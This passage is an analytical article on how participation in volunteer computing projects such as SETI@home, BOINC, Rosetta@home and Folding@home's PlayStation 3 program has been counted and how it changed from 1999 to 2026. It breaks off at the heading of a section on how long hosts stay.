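# Participation rates in volunteer computing, from SETI@home to Folding@home's COVID-19 surge

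## What volunteer computing is and how its projects count machines

Volunteer computing uses devices that members of the public lend without pay to run research calculations. Most of the devices are home desktops and laptops, though projects have also used phones and game consoles. Owners install a program that uses their spare processor time, and they pay for the hardware, electricity and internet connection. The earliest projects, in 1996 and 1997, dealt with prime numbers and cryptography. The computer scientist Luis Sarmenta coined the term, according to Anderson's *BOINC* (2018), which describes the software that most such projects use.

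It is hard to look up how much computing the public lends because the statistics that projects have published for more than 25 years rarely measure the same thing. Some are counts of people and others are counts of computers. Some include everyone who ever joined, while others include only those who returned work in the past week. Two accurate counts of the same pool can therefore differ tenfold. Figures for computing power also rest on assumptions about machines that nobody has inspected.

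### SETI@home, BOINC and Folding@home

A team at the Space Sciences Laboratory of the University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home in May 1999 to search radio-telescope recordings for signals from extraterrestrial civilizations. Most of the recordings came from the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues recount in *SETI@home* (2025) that the team first wrote its own software and that volunteers had to install a new version whenever the analysis changed. In 2005 the project moved to BOINC.

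BOINC, the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing, is general-purpose software for running volunteer projects. David Anderson's team at Berkeley began it in 2002 with money from the US National Science Foundation, and the first project to use it started in 2004. Each research group operates its own BOINC server, and volunteers choose which projects to support. The software is still in use. BOINC Synergy's *Active BOINC Projects* includes an AI training project that started in January 2026.

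Folding@home simulates how proteins fold and move. Vijay Pande's group at Stanford University launched it in October 2000, as Larson, Snow and colleagues (2009) report in *Folding@Home and Genome@Home*. The project has its own software and servers. Greg Bowman, a former graduate student in Pande's laboratory, became director in 2018, according to Folding@home's *Gregory Bowman, PhD*. He runs the project from the University of Pennsylvania with a consortium of laboratories that design the simulations.

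### From download to credit

A volunteer first downloads the client, the program that does a project's work on a host. A host is one computer, console or phone, and one volunteer may own several. With BOINC, the volunteer opens an account with a project and attaches the client to it. The client then contacts the project's server, describes the host's processors, memory, disk and operating system, and requests enough work to keep the host busy for a while. The client always starts the connection, using the ordinary web protocol, so firewalls that block incoming connections do not stop it.

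The server replies with work units, which are self-contained pieces of computation, each with its input data and the program to process it. In SETI@home, each unit was 107 seconds of telescope signal from one narrow band of frequencies.

BOINC normally runs work at the operating system's lowest priority, so the owner's programs go first. Programs for graphics processors (GPUs) run at normal priority because they perform poorly otherwise. Owners can limit BOINC's hours, memory and share of processor time, and can prevent it from computing while they are using the machine. On phones, BOINC waits until the battery is full and the charger is connected. Every few minutes the client prompts the scientific program to save its state, so a host switched off partway through a work unit can usually resume it later.

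When the client finishes a work unit, it uploads the result and requests another. According to *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021), if the Folding@home server that issued the work is offline, the result goes to a collection server, which holds it until the issuing server is back online. The issuing server then uses the result to determine what to compute next.

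Some hosts never return their work units, so BOINC gives each unit a deadline. Anderson suggests a few weeks for work that is not urgent. If the deadline passes without a result, the server treats the unit as lost and creates another copy for a different host.

Some results come back wrong because of an overheated processor, a bug or a volunteer trying to collect credit for work never done. The usual remedy is replication, in which the server sends the same work unit to two unrelated hosts and accepts the result if they agree. Otherwise it sends the unit to a third host, and so on. Correct results can differ slightly between processors, so SETI@home accepted two results if their frequencies matched within 0.1 hertz and their signal powers within 1%.

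Replication at least halves the pool's useful capacity. To reduce this loss, BOINC counts consecutive verified results for each host and program version, and above a threshold it checks that host only occasionally. Korpela and colleagues report that this cut the overhead in SETI@home from 50% to a few percent. The reduction matters when comparing statistics across years, because a host that repeats another's calculation still counts as an active machine.

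Finally, the volunteer earns credit. Credit itself has no cash value, but projects publish rankings of individuals and teams, and some SETI@home volunteers bought computers with several GPUs to climb them. BOINC grants 200 units of credit for a day's work by a processor that scores a billion operations per second on a standard benchmark. Folding@home uses a benchmark machine to set a different points scale, and its *Points Overview* describes a bonus for prompt completion. The two scales have no fixed conversion rate.

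### Why the pieces must be independent

A supercomputer's processors constantly exchange data over very fast links. Home computers cannot do this because communication between them is easily thousands of times slower, by Larson and colleagues' estimate, and any of them may drop out without notice. For Larson and colleagues, the ideal work unit needed little memory and about 100 kilobytes of data transfer, and kept a processor busy for several hours to a few days.

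SETI@home's work divided naturally into independent pieces, since one stretch of signal can be searched without reference to the next. Protein folding did not divide naturally, because a simulation advances in tiny time steps, each dependent on the last. At the time, a single processor would have needed decades to simulate even a fast-folding protein.

Pande's group got round this with statistics. Suppose a protein has one energy barrier to cross and crosses it at random at an average rate *k*. The probability density for folding at time *t* is then *k*e^(−*kt*), and the average wait is 1/*k*. If *M* computers each simulate the same protein, the density for the first one to fold is *Mk*e^(−*Mkt*), so the average wait falls to 1/(*Mk*). A calculation that takes 30 years on one processor takes about 10 days on 1,000.

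The simulations don't need data from one another, so losing one of the thousand hosts increases the expected wait by about a tenth of a percent. In a tightly coupled calculation, the other 999 might have to stop until somebody replaced the missing one.

The simulations are not fully independent when a protein passes through intermediate states. As soon as one simulation reaches a new state, the method restarts all of them from that state, so the server has to coordinate the hosts from time to time. Some problems can't be divided at all. Anderson calls volunteer computing less suited to work that needs extreme amounts of memory or a lot of communication for each unit of computing.

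### People, machines and totals

Reports of participation often confuse several things, most simply people and machines. A volunteer with a desktop, a laptop and an office computer is one person and three hosts. Counts of machines can also be ambiguous. Folding@home (2010) announced that a bug had made its statistics page count a client that used several processors as one CPU. A decade later, volunteers in the project's forum thread *F@H OS Stats* quoted figures for "total CPUs", "CPU cores" and "CPUs" within a few posts of each other, and the largest was more than 20 times the smallest.

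Adding up the host counts on several BOINC projects' own pages also gives too high a total, because one host can work for many projects and is counted in each. BOINC gives each host an identifier that is the same across projects, and statistics sites use it to remove the duplicates.

A registered volunteer has an account but may have stopped contributing years ago or never finished a work unit, so registration counts don't measure activity. They can also omit people, as when Folding@home accepted anonymous contributors but left them out of its published number of donors.

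Cumulative totals cause the largest distortions. They include every host that ever took part, so they never fall, even when a project is losing machines. In the table that Folding@home published in November 2010, the total number of processors was nearly 13 times the number of active ones. For PlayStation 3 consoles, the total was 36 times the active number.

The last confusion is between peak and sustained power, and it depends partly on how a project decides which hosts are active.

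### The activity window

Projects count a host as active if it has returned work within a stated recent period, called the activity window, because they cannot monitor hosts continuously. Folding@home's machines, for example, contact its servers only at the start and end of each work unit, which can be tens of minutes to a few days apart, as Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues explain in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (2021). Between those contacts, the project cannot tell whether a host is still computing or its owner has discarded it.

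Projects have no standard time window for counting active machines. In 2010 Folding@home used 50 days for ordinary processors, 15 for PlayStation 3 consoles and 10 for GPUs, whose work units had shorter deadlines. Zimmerman and colleagues counted devices over three days, and noted that the project's website used a longer window "for historical reasons". LHC@home, a BOINC project for physics at CERN, lists computers active in the past 30 days and shows when each last made contact. A computer can make contact without earning any credit, so a count of contacts may exceed a count of computers that returned work.

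Suppose a hypothetical project has exactly 1,000 hosts on any given day, and each returns one work unit a day. Every night 20 hosts leave for good and 20 new ones replace them. A three-day count includes today's 1,000 hosts and the 40 that left on the previous two nights, for a total of 1,040. A 50-day count includes today's hosts and the 980 that left on the previous 49 nights, for a total of 1,980, although the project still has only 1,000 hosts at a time and completes the same amount of work each day.

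Now suppose that 600 hosts quit together on the night of day 0, and that afterwards nobody joins or leaves.

| Day | Hosts computing | Three-day count | 50-day count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 1,980 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 1,920 |
| 30 | 400 | 400 | 1,380 |
| 49 | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The three-day count reaches the true figure on day 3. The 50-day count is still nearly five times too high that day, and it falls gradually over the next seven weeks even though the actual drop was sudden. Both counts show growth without this delay, because they include a new host as soon as it returns its first work unit.

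Short windows can miss slow hosts that never stop computing. A host that returns a work unit every six days falls outside a three-day window about half the time. The short window is still the better guide to the power available at a given moment, while the long one comes closer to the number of machines that have taken part recently. A contributor to another Folding@home forum thread, *Statistics (not the usual...)*, made a similar complaint about the 50-day figures, saying that some of the machines had dropped out, some might appear twice, and not all of them ran around the clock.

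### What a FLOPS figure measures

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second. A teraFLOPS is 10^12 operations per second, a petaFLOPS 10^15 and an exaFLOPS 10^18. A host that sustains one teraFLOPS for a day completes 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP.

Computing power is a better measure of a project's capacity than the number of hosts, because hosts differ so much in speed. On Windows computers, the median SETI@home work unit took 8,229 seconds on an ordinary processor and 548 seconds with the most widely used program for NVIDIA GPUs.

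"Peak" has two meanings. A device's peak is its theoretical maximum speed, and for GPUs BOINC uses the manufacturer's estimate. Real programs run slower because processors spend time waiting for memory and for each other, and GPUs typically fall much further below their peak than CPUs do. A project's peak is usually the highest computing power it reached at any moment. Sustained power is the average over a longer period, including the hours when hosts are off or busy with their owners' work.

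BOINC grants credit only for completed work, so credit can be used to estimate a project's sustained computing power. A project that grants 200 million credits a day is averaging about one petaFLOPS. This estimate is probably too high. When a project cannot work out the number of operations in advance, BOINC multiplies running time by the device's peak speed, then scales the result to the most efficient version of the program, but even that version runs below peak speed.

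In 2020, Folding@home estimated its computing power by counting devices and multiplying by an assumed speed for each type. Zimmerman and colleagues assumed 0.0127 teraFLOPS for each processor core and 1.672 for each GPU. These values are cautious, since a good graphics card from 2014 could reach 5 teraFLOPS. But the method also treats every device counted in the three-day window as computing at the same moment, which raises the estimate.

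The same paper gives a second value for each GPU, 3.53 teraFLOPS. The two values describe the same speed but count operations differently. Native FLOPS count the operations the hardware performs, while x86-equivalent FLOPS estimate how many operations the same calculation would take on an ordinary PC (x86) processor. According to Folding@home's question-and-answer page, *FLOPS*, an exponential counts as one native operation on a GPU but as 20 x86-equivalent operations, and a square root counts as one native operation but as 15 x86-equivalent operations. Additions and multiplications count once in both systems.

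Most operations are simple, so the gap between the native and x86 counts is modest. If one operation in ten were an exponential, ten native operations would count as 29 in x86 terms. Folding@home put the overall ratio closer to two, and the two GPU values above have a ratio of 2.11. For ordinary processors the two counts are identical. In the 2010 table, the x86 figure for ATI's graphics cards was only about 5% above the native one, because their program had to calculate forces twice where others did so once, and the x86 count left out the duplicates.

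Folding@home introduced the second measure, x86-equivalent FLOPS, to make its numbers comparable with others'. When it announced the change, it said that its native counts had been deliberately conservative and that the new ones would raise its estimate of total power. The exaFLOPS figure in Zimmerman and colleagues' paper is x86-equivalent. GPUs supplied most of that power, so the native figure is roughly half as large.

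## How many machines SETI@home and BOINC drew, 1999–2026

SETI@home peaked soon after its launch, which media around the world covered for about a year. Korpela and colleagues put the peak at about one million active participants, after which the number gradually declined. BOINC as a whole peaked much later, at more than 800,000 hosts between 2016 and 2018, and had about 131,000 in August 2026.

### SETI@home's long decline

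Figures for the early years are rough. *HEP@Home*, a 2004 description of a BOINC-based system for particle physics, put SETI@home at about one million computers and 60 teraFLOPS, without specifying how recently a computer had to have been active to be counted. The often-quoted total of 5.2 million participants is cumulative. The BOINC version of SETI@home had only 1.8 million registered accounts in March 2020, so at least 3.4 million of those participants never registered for it.

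Anderson and Fedak's *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* gives the first precise count. On 10 February 2006, 331,785 hosts, owned by about 188,000 people, had completed work in the previous two weeks. Nearly three quarters of the owners had a single host, but 59% of the hosts belonged to people with more than one, and one user had 2,987.

A year later, *Astrophysics in 2006* (2007) reported just under 600,000 participants on more than 1.3 million computers. Those figures are almost certainly cumulative and don't mean that the project quadrupled in a year. Korpela and colleagues put the number of active hosts at 350,000 in 2006, falling to 140,000 in 2020. A count from March 2020, the project's last month, agrees with theirs, with 144,779 active hosts and 91,454 active users.

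The number of people halved in 14 years, a loss of about 5% a year. The earlier fall, from a million to 188,000 in about six years, was much steeper. The move to BOINC in 2005 probably caused part of it, because volunteers had to install different software to continue.

### Fewer hosts, more computing

SETI@home's throughput rose from about 100 teraFLOPS in 2006 to 600 in 2020, while its number of hosts fell by 60%. The average host therefore did about 15 times as much computing in 2020 as in 2006, an improvement of roughly 21% a year. As long as machines improve at that rate, a project can lose a sixth of its hosts every year without losing any computing power.

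Korpela and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher clock speeds, more processors per computer, and SETI@home's ability from about 2010 to use GPUs, which were 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary processors. GPU programs eventually did 86% of the project's computing on Windows.

The number of processors per computer grew. In the 2006 sample, only a quarter of hosts had two or more. By 2018 the average device had between five and six processor cores, going by Anderson's totals of 4 million cores and 700,000 devices. At Einstein@Home, a BOINC project that searches for signals from spinning neutron stars, the average was about 12 in late 2024.

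The trend also continued at Einstein@Home after SETI@home closed. The project's *server status page* from about April 2024 listed 32,998 hosts active in the previous two weeks and 9.4 petaFLOPS. A later copy, *Project daemons*, probably from December 2024, listed 31,029 hosts and 12.5 petaFLOPS. The number of hosts had fallen by 6%, but their total number of cores had risen slightly.

The increase in petaFLOPS is less certain than the increase in cores, because Einstein@Home calculates its petaFLOPS figure from credit. The credit it granted in the week before the later copy corresponds to only about 4.5 petaFLOPS on BOINC's standard scale. Averaging over earlier weeks may explain some of the gap between this and the project's own figure.

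SETI@home's figures are similarly inconsistent. Korpela and colleagues estimate that the project used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in total. But they give a rate of 600 teraFLOPS for its final year, which would total only 4 × 10^23 FLOP if sustained for all 21 years. Either the total is too high or the yearly rates are too low.

Throughput also held up because a small number of volunteers contributed a great deal. *Powershare Mechanics* (2019) gives figures for Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency that rewards people for BOINC work. In December 2018 Gridcoin's team had 3,019 active users, less than 2% of BOINC's volunteers, and supplied over a quarter of BOINC's 27 petaFLOPS. That is an average of more than 2 teraFLOPS each, nearly 20 times the average for everybody else. A project can therefore lose thousands of people who each run one old laptop with little effect on its throughput, but losing a few hundred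 of its heaviest contributors would cause an immediate, noticeable drop.

### Why SETI@home stopped sending work

SETI@home stopped distributing work on 31 March 2020. According to its announcement, which Adafruit's *SETI@home hibernation* (2020) reproduces, the team had reached "the point of diminishing returns" and had analyzed all the data it needed for the time being. Managing the volunteers' processing also took a lot of work, and the team wanted to spend its time finishing the analysis and writing a journal paper. SETI Institute's *SETI@home Going into Hibernation* gives the same reasons.

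Volunteers' computers had returned about 12 billion detections, brief excesses of radio power that were unlikely to be due to chance. The Berkeley team still had to remove those caused by human transmitters and look for groups that might share a distant source. The team eventually chose 200 candidates to observe again with the FAST radio telescope in China, and published its account of the project in 2025.

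Supporting the volunteers was a lot of work for a small academic group. The team had about 20 servers and had outgrown its laboratory's internet connection. It maintained dozens of versions of the client for different processors, graphics cards and operating systems. Volunteers helped by writing some of these versions and moderating the message boards.

SETI@home did not stop because of a shortage of volunteers. It still had more than 90,000 active users, and its throughput was about six times its 2006 level. The announcement expressed the hope that other Berkeley astronomers would find a use for the "huge computing capabilities" that the project was about to leave idle.

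### BOINC as a whole

Recruiting by other projects kept BOINC's total growing for years while SETI@home shrank. Guinness World Records' *largest computing grid* lists 527,880 active hosts and 5.4 petaFLOPS for August 2010. In November 2010, all volunteer computing supplied over 7 petaFLOPS, according to *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (2010). *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018) reports that by early 2018 BOINC had 175,000 active volunteers with 858,000 computers and 22.6 petaFLOPS.

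Two other widely repeated totals are 834,000 hosts in 2016 and 136,000 in November 2021. Sources usually give them without saying how recently a host had to be active to be counted, but they are consistent with earlier and later counts. On 13 August 2026 BOINC had 130,853 active hosts, belonging to 25,314 people.

| Date | Pool | Active users | Active hosts | PetaFLOPS | Activity window | Source |
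|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2000 | SETI@home | About 1 million | – | – | None given | Korpela and colleagues |
| 2004 | SETI@home | – | About 1 million | 0.06 | None given | *HEP@Home* |
| February 2006 | SETI@home | 188,267 | 331,785 | 0.096 | Two weeks | Anderson and Fedak |
| March 2020 | SETI@home | 91,454 | 144,779 | 0.6 | None given | Project statistics; petaFLOPS from Korpela and colleagues |
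| August 2010 | BOINC | – | 527,880 | 5.4 | None given | Guinness World Records |
| 2016 | BOINC | – | About 834,000 | – | None given | Widely repeated total |
| Early 2018 | BOINC | 175,000 | 858,000 | 22.6 | None given | *Personal Volunteer Computing* |
| December 2018 | BOINC | – | – | 27 | None given | *Powershare Mechanics* |
| November 2021 | BOINC | – | About 136,000 | – | None given | Widely repeated total |
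| August 2026 | BOINC | 25,314 | 130,853 | 15.2 | None given | BOINC-wide statistics |

In 2006, Anderson and Fedak expected the number of hosts to increase significantly and many projects to have hundreds of thousands each. Twenty years later, all the BOINC projects together have fewer than half as many hosts as SETI@home alone had in 2006.

### Why the total fell after 2018

Between early 2018 and August 2026, BOINC lost about 150,000 active users and 727,000 active hosts. SETI@home's closure, a change in how statistics sites count, and volunteers quitting could each have contributed, and the explanation for the loss of users differs from the explanation for the loss of hosts.

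The closure of SETI@home and ordinary attrition are enough to explain the fall in the number of people taking part. BOINC was already losing volunteers long before SETI@home closed. *BOINC - Active user trend*, an undated post on the blogging site Steemit, used data from the statistics site BOINCstats to show that the number of "long-term active users" had fallen by 112,013, or almost 40%, in five years. That would have left about 170,000, close to the 175,000 counted in early 2018, so the post probably dates from around then.

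If losses had continued at that rate, the 175,000 volunteers of early 2018 would have fallen to about 143,000 by the end of March 2020. Subtracting SETI@home's 91,000 leaves about 51,000, and another six years of losses at the same rate would reduce that to about 27,000. The actual count in August 2026 was 25,314.

This close agreement is partly luck. The calculation leaves out everyone who joined during the pandemic and assumes that all of SETI@home's users left BOINC when the project closed. Some must have stayed, since 17% of SETI@home's users also took part in other BOINC projects in 2006. If the same share stayed in 2020, the calculation gives about 35,000. Even so, most of the drop in the number of people can be explained without a change in how they were counted.

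The fall in hosts is harder to explain. SETI@home had 145,000 hosts, so its closure can account for at most 20% of the fall. About 58,000 of the users who disappeared did not belong to SETI@home. If they had two hosts each, which is typical of Einstein@Home, they account for another 16%. That leaves about 466,000 hosts, nearly two thirds of the fall, that neither the closure nor the departure of ordinary volunteers can explain.

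The 2018 count of 858,000 active BOINC hosts may have been too high. Anderson's figure of 700,000 devices covered all volunteer computing projects, including those such as Folding@home that do not use BOINC, so BOINC alone must have had fewer. Unless it lost a great many hosts within months, the 858,000 must rest on a looser definition of an active host.

Another possibility is that a few accounts with enormous numbers of machines came and went. BOINC had nearly five hosts per volunteer in 2018, against fewer than two at SETI@home. At NumberFields@home, a mathematics project, 16,210 users and 2.7 million computers have earned credit, according to NumberFields@home's *Server status* from about April 2026. That is 167 computers per user. Some machines may be counted more than once, since resetting the BOINC client can create a new host record.

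The large fleets seem somewhat more likely than a change in counting to be the main cause. BOINC still had about five hosts per volunteer in August 2026, and a stricter method of counting machines would probably have reduced that ratio. But a shorter activity window could have cut users and hosts together, so a change in counting remains possible.

Between early 2018 and August 2026, BOINC's hosts fell by 85% but its throughput fell by only about a third, so the missing machines had not been doing much computing. SETI@home's 600 teraFLOPS was less than 3% of BOINC's total in 2018, so its closure removed very little computing power, although it took away a large share of the volunteers.

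### The pandemic at Rosetta@home and World Community Grid

While SETI@home was closing, Rosetta@home was growing rapidly. This BOINC project at the University of Washington predicts the shapes of proteins. In early 2020, it began working on the virus that causes COVID-19. On 15 February, the project's front page showed 110 new hosts in a day and an estimated 262 teraFLOPS (Rosetta@home, 2020). An archived copy of the page from 27 April showed 7,984 new hosts in a day and 1,824 teraFLOPS (Rosetta@home, 2020).

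In those ten weeks the project registered about 367,000 hosts but only 47,000 users. Existing members must have connected many of the machines, or some new users must have connected many each. SETI@home stopped sending out work midway through this period, so some of the new hosts had probably moved from there, but SETI@home had too few hosts to account for more than about 40% of them.

The sevenfold rise in computing power is more reliable than either of the two figures behind it. On both dates, the front page's estimate in teraFLOPS equals the previous day's credit divided by 100,000. BOINC's standard scale uses twice as much credit per teraFLOPS, which would halve the April figure to about 0.9 petaFLOPS. In Chilean's forum thread at the time, *Total R@H Computing Power*, a volunteer called Grant advised taking such estimates with "an ocean of salt" because BOINC projects grant credit in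 different ways. The number of successful tasks per day, which does not depend on credit, rose by nearly as much, from 124,000 to 803,000.

The surge did not last. By 19 September 2020 Rosetta@home had about 55,000 active computers and 488 teraFLOPS, roughly a quarter of its April figure. Rosetta@home's *Project status* (2025) shows 22,084 computers with recent credit and 33 teraFLOPS on 18 January 2025. Hosts were working on 51,000 tasks that day, compared with more than a million in April 2020 and 293,000 before the pandemic.

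Volunteers losing interest is only part of the explanation. On one day in January 2025, Rosetta@home had no tasks waiting to be sent, so a host that requested work might not have received any. The owner of such a host can appear to have left even though the client is still running. As with SETI@home, the supply of work was the limit that day, and a count of active hosts cannot distinguish a shortage of tasks from a loss of volunteers.

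The cumulative total kept rising. Rosetta@home listed about 1.6 million more hosts in January 2025 than in April 2020, but only 31,000 more users.

World Community Grid, which runs medical and environmental research on BOINC, started a COVID-19 project in May 2020. It had 47,599 active users in December 2018, according to *Powershare Mechanics*. (The same source gives its computing power as 792,885 teraFLOPS, nearly 30 times the total for all of BOINC; the unit was presumably gigaFLOPS.) By January 2023 it had 23,248 active users and 57,672 active devices, so any volunteers it gained from the pandemic had not made up for those it lost. Some members may have left because IBM transferred World Community Grid to the Krembil Research Institute in Toronto in 2021.

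### Recent counts

Einstein@Home now supplies most of BOINC's computing power. It provided 12.5 petaFLOPS in late 2024, compared with 15.2 for all of BOINC in August 2026, with only about a quarter as many hosts. Many of the other projects are small. GPUGRID, which simulates biological molecules on GPUs, lists 1,754 active computers in its *View breakdown by BOINC version* (2026).

| Project | Date | Active users | Active hosts | PetaFLOPS | Activity window | Source |
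|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein@Home | Probably December 2024 | 15,430 | 31,029 | 12.5 | Two weeks | Einstein@Home |
| Rosetta@home | January 2025 | 12,172 | 22,084 | 0.033 | "Recent credit" | Rosetta@home |
| World Community Grid | January 2023 | 23,248 | 57,672 | 0.4 | None given | Project statistics |
| NumberFields@home | About April 2026 | 1,863 | 10,826 | – | "Recent credit" | NumberFields@home |
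| GPUGRID | About June 2026 | – | 1,754 | – | None given | GPUGRID |

World Community Grid's *By project* (2026) provides a more recent figure, but it measures processor time. It records 496 years of running time for a single day in February 2026. Each task counts separately, so a host with 12 cores can contribute 12 days of running time in a day. The total is equivalent to about 181,000 tasks running around the clock. If the hosts had as many cores as Einstein@Home's and never stopped, about 15,000 of them would be enough, but it would take more if they ran for only part of the day. This estimate is probably well below the number of devices in 2023, yet the day's running time was more than 40% above the project's average since 2004.

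## How people join, how long they stay and how many hours their machines give

A project's number of active hosts depends on how many join each day and how long they stay. Its computing power also depends on how fast those hosts are and how many hours their owners let them work. SETI@home's records from 2006 to 2010 are the best evidence on how long hosts stay and how much they work. There is much less evidence on how readily people join, although the largest estimates of what volunteer computing could supply depend on how readily they do.

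### Do 5–10% of people take part?

Anderson writes that 5–10% of people who learn about volunteer computing participate. He uses this range to estimate how much computing power the world's consumer computers could provide. In 2018 there were more than 2 billion consumer desktops and laptops, and he put the peak speed of current models at over 3 teraFLOPS, for a total of 6,000 exaFLOPS. If 5–10% of these computers took part and were available 60% of the time, they would supply 180 to 360 exaFLOPS. Volunteers were supplying 93 petaFLOPS at the time, about 1/2,000 of the lower figure. One problem with the estimate is that it assumes every computer owner has learned about volunteer computing.

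Anderson cites two studies for the range. *Increasing Participation in Volunteer Computing* (2011), a five-page conference paper, is about why people do not take part. According to its abstract, how the researchers described projects made no difference to how likely people were to participate. The abstract gives no participation rate and does not specify whether participating meant running the software for months, installing it once or just agreeing to do so. Study participants also probably give a project more attention than someone skimming a news story would.

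The other study is the 2012 journal version of *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts*. The 2010 version covers only computers that had already joined SETI@home, so it has no information about people who declined. Anderson probably cites the study for another claim in the same sentence, that desktops are available to compute about 60% of the time and mobile devices about 40%. But the 2010 version "did not consider host availability at a detailed level", and it included almost no mobile devices, since more than 99% of its hosts ran Windows, Mac OS X or Linux. The journal version may have added data on availability and mobile devices.

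The 5–10% range is therefore best treated as an informed guess. SETI@home had a cumulative total of 5.2 million participants, so at that rate between 52 million and 104 million people would have learned about it. That is believable given the worldwide coverage of its launch, but nobody measured the audience. Most of the 5.2 million had left by the time Anderson and Fedak counted active hosts in 2006, so even an accurate joining rate would not show how many people were taking part at any given moment.

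### Who volunteers and why

Surveys have found that most volunteers are male, middle-aged IT professionals, according to Anderson. *Gender and volunteer computing* (Raoking, Cohoon and colleagues, 2014) reports that women are typically less than a tenth of a project's participants. In Anderson and Fedak's data for February 2006, 40% of SETI@home's hosts were in the United States, and about three quarters were in just ten countries, all of them rich. Volunteers stated their own country, but their answers roughly matched their hosts' time zones.

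A joining rate measured among people who manage computers for a living would probably be higher than the general public's. They can install the client easily, are less likely to worry about what it does, and may have several machines to run it on.

Nov, Arazy and Anderson, in *Technology-Mediated Citizen Science Participation*, describe volunteer computing as passive participation with low "task granularity", their term for the smallest investment a person must make in order to contribute. Once the client is running, a volunteer need do nothing more. The same three researchers surveyed 274 randomly selected SETI@home participants and compared their answers with the project's logs of what each had contributed. What motivates people depends largely on the kind of project, Nov explained in Communications of the ACM's *What Motivates Volunteer Computing Contributors?*

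Volunteers tend to say they take part mainly to contribute to science, and secondly because they enjoy competing with others for credit. Some seem to treat science as their official reason and competition as a less worthy, unofficial one. If so, questionnaires understate how much the rankings matter.

In *Scientists@Home*, Nov, Arazy and Anderson (2014) examined how volunteers' motives affect the quantity and quality of their contributions. Such surveys can help explain why some volunteers do more than others. Because they cover only people who have joined, they can't show why most people who hear about a project never install the software.

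### Publicity

New hosts arrive in bursts. Anderson and Fedak's graph of SETI@home arrivals has jumps that coincide with public-relations events and gaps from times when the project's servers were down. The pandemic later caused much larger jumps at several projects.

Such attention is hard to sustain. Anderson writes that mass media covered the early projects between 1999 and 2001 but have paid little attention since. He also blames BOINC's original design, in which every project recruits for itself. Because each project is a separate brand, the public gets a confusing picture of volunteer computing. Volunteers also tend to stick with the projects they know, so a research group that starts a new one may not attract any.

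Anderson responded with Science United, a website where volunteers choose areas of science and the software assigns them to projects. This makes joining simpler and lets a new project start with a guaranteed share of an existing pool of computing power. It doesn't by itself make more people aware of volunteer computing.

### Software from companies

Large companies have tried to recruit volunteers through products that people already use. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted their own version of the BOINC client, called Progress thru Processors, Power to Give and Power Sleep respectively. According to Anderson, none of them led to a significant long-term increase in volunteers.

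Google had early success recruiting volunteers for Folding@home through its browser toolbar, which added 20,000 machines when the project had about 10,000 active processors, according to an encyclopedia article on Bionity. The toolbar version could run only one of the project's simulation programs and gave users few options for names and teams. Most later volunteers chose the ordinary client, and the toolbar version eventually closed because so few new people were using it.

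Folding@home's *Project Timeline* shows that its Android app, first developed with Sony, left Google Play in February 2018 and that its version for the Chrome browser ended in June 2019. BOINC runs on Android but not on iPhones, because Apple does not allow apps to download executable code.

### The PlayStation 3

Sony's PlayStation 3 is the best-documented case of recruiting volunteers through a product. In March 2007 Sony added Folding@home to the console's network menu, where owners could start it by selecting an icon. They could also set it to run whenever the console was idle, but this option was off by default.

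Sony's *PlayStation®3 Users Significantly Contribute to the Folding@Home™ Program* (2007) reported that more than 250,000 PlayStation 3 users registered with Folding@home in the first month. The number of active PCs in the project also rose by 20% that month, which Sony attributed to a "halo-effect" from the console. Registrations had reached nearly 600,000 by September, according to Sony's *Playstation®3 Helps Folding@home Become the First Distributed Computing Network* (2007), and over one million by February 2008, according to its *One Million PlayStation®3 Users Particpate in Folding@Home Research Project* (2008). New registrations averaged about 8,000 a day in the first month and about 2,400 a day over the next five months.

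Sony ended the program in November 2012. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 System Software Update (v4.30)* (2012) thanked the "more than 15 million users" who had participated since 2007 and donated over 100 million hours of computing. That user count is a cumulative total, though IPS News' *Folding@Home had settled into a low-profile niche. Then came COVID-19* describes it as the number of users at the program's peak.

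The figure of 15 million does not match Folding@home's own counts, even as a cumulative total. The project's statistics page reported both active consoles and all consoles that had ever taken part. Contributors to the forum thread *Overall F@H Stats Graph?* recovered two copies of the page from early 2010, and the project published another that November. The last plausible count of active consoles for 2011 comes from the forum thread *Client stats seem off*. Within weeks the page showed only 163 active consoles, and Vijay Pande confirmed that there seemed to be a problem with the reporting.

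| Date | Ever joined | Active consoles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | More than 250,000 users | – | Sony |
| September 2007 | Nearly 600,000 users | – | Sony |
| February 2008 | More than 1 million users | – | Sony |
| February 2010 | 928,604 consoles | 37,765 | *Overall F@H Stats Graph?* |
| May 2010 | 971,898 consoles | 30,672 | *Overall F@H Stats Graph?* |
| November 2010 | 1,034,788 consoles | 28,360 | Folding@home |
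| November 2011 | – | About 21,000 | *Client stats seem off* |
| October 2012 | More than 15 million users | – | PlayStation Blog |

By November 2010 the project's count of consoles was growing by about 380 a day. At that rate it would have reached 1.3 million by the time the program ended, less than a tenth of Sony's figure. One likely explanation is that Sony counted everyone who had opened Life with PlayStation, the application that by then contained Folding@home, whether or not they were interested in Folding@home.

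Most of the 15 million users seem to have done very little. 100 million hours among 15 million users averages less than seven hours each, and a PS3 took about eight hours to finish one work unit. If 1.3 million consoles did all the work, they averaged about 77 hours each, enough for nine or ten work units.

The PS3 also allows a rough check of the 5–10% claim, because the number of consoles is known. Sony's *Registered Accounts on PlayStation®Network Exceed 20 Million Worldwide* gives a total of 21.3 million as of December 2008. Folding@home had counted 928,604 consoles by February 2010, when there were more PS3s in the world, so at most 4.4% had ever taken part. That is close to the bottom of Anderson's range, even though conditions were unusually favorable, with the program built into the console's menu and Sony promoting it. Some owners probably never noticed the icon, and the rate among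 those who did would be higher.

The share active at any one time was much smaller. In February 2010, less than 0.2% of all consoles were active, and for every active console, about 24 others had taken part and stopped.

### How long hosts stay

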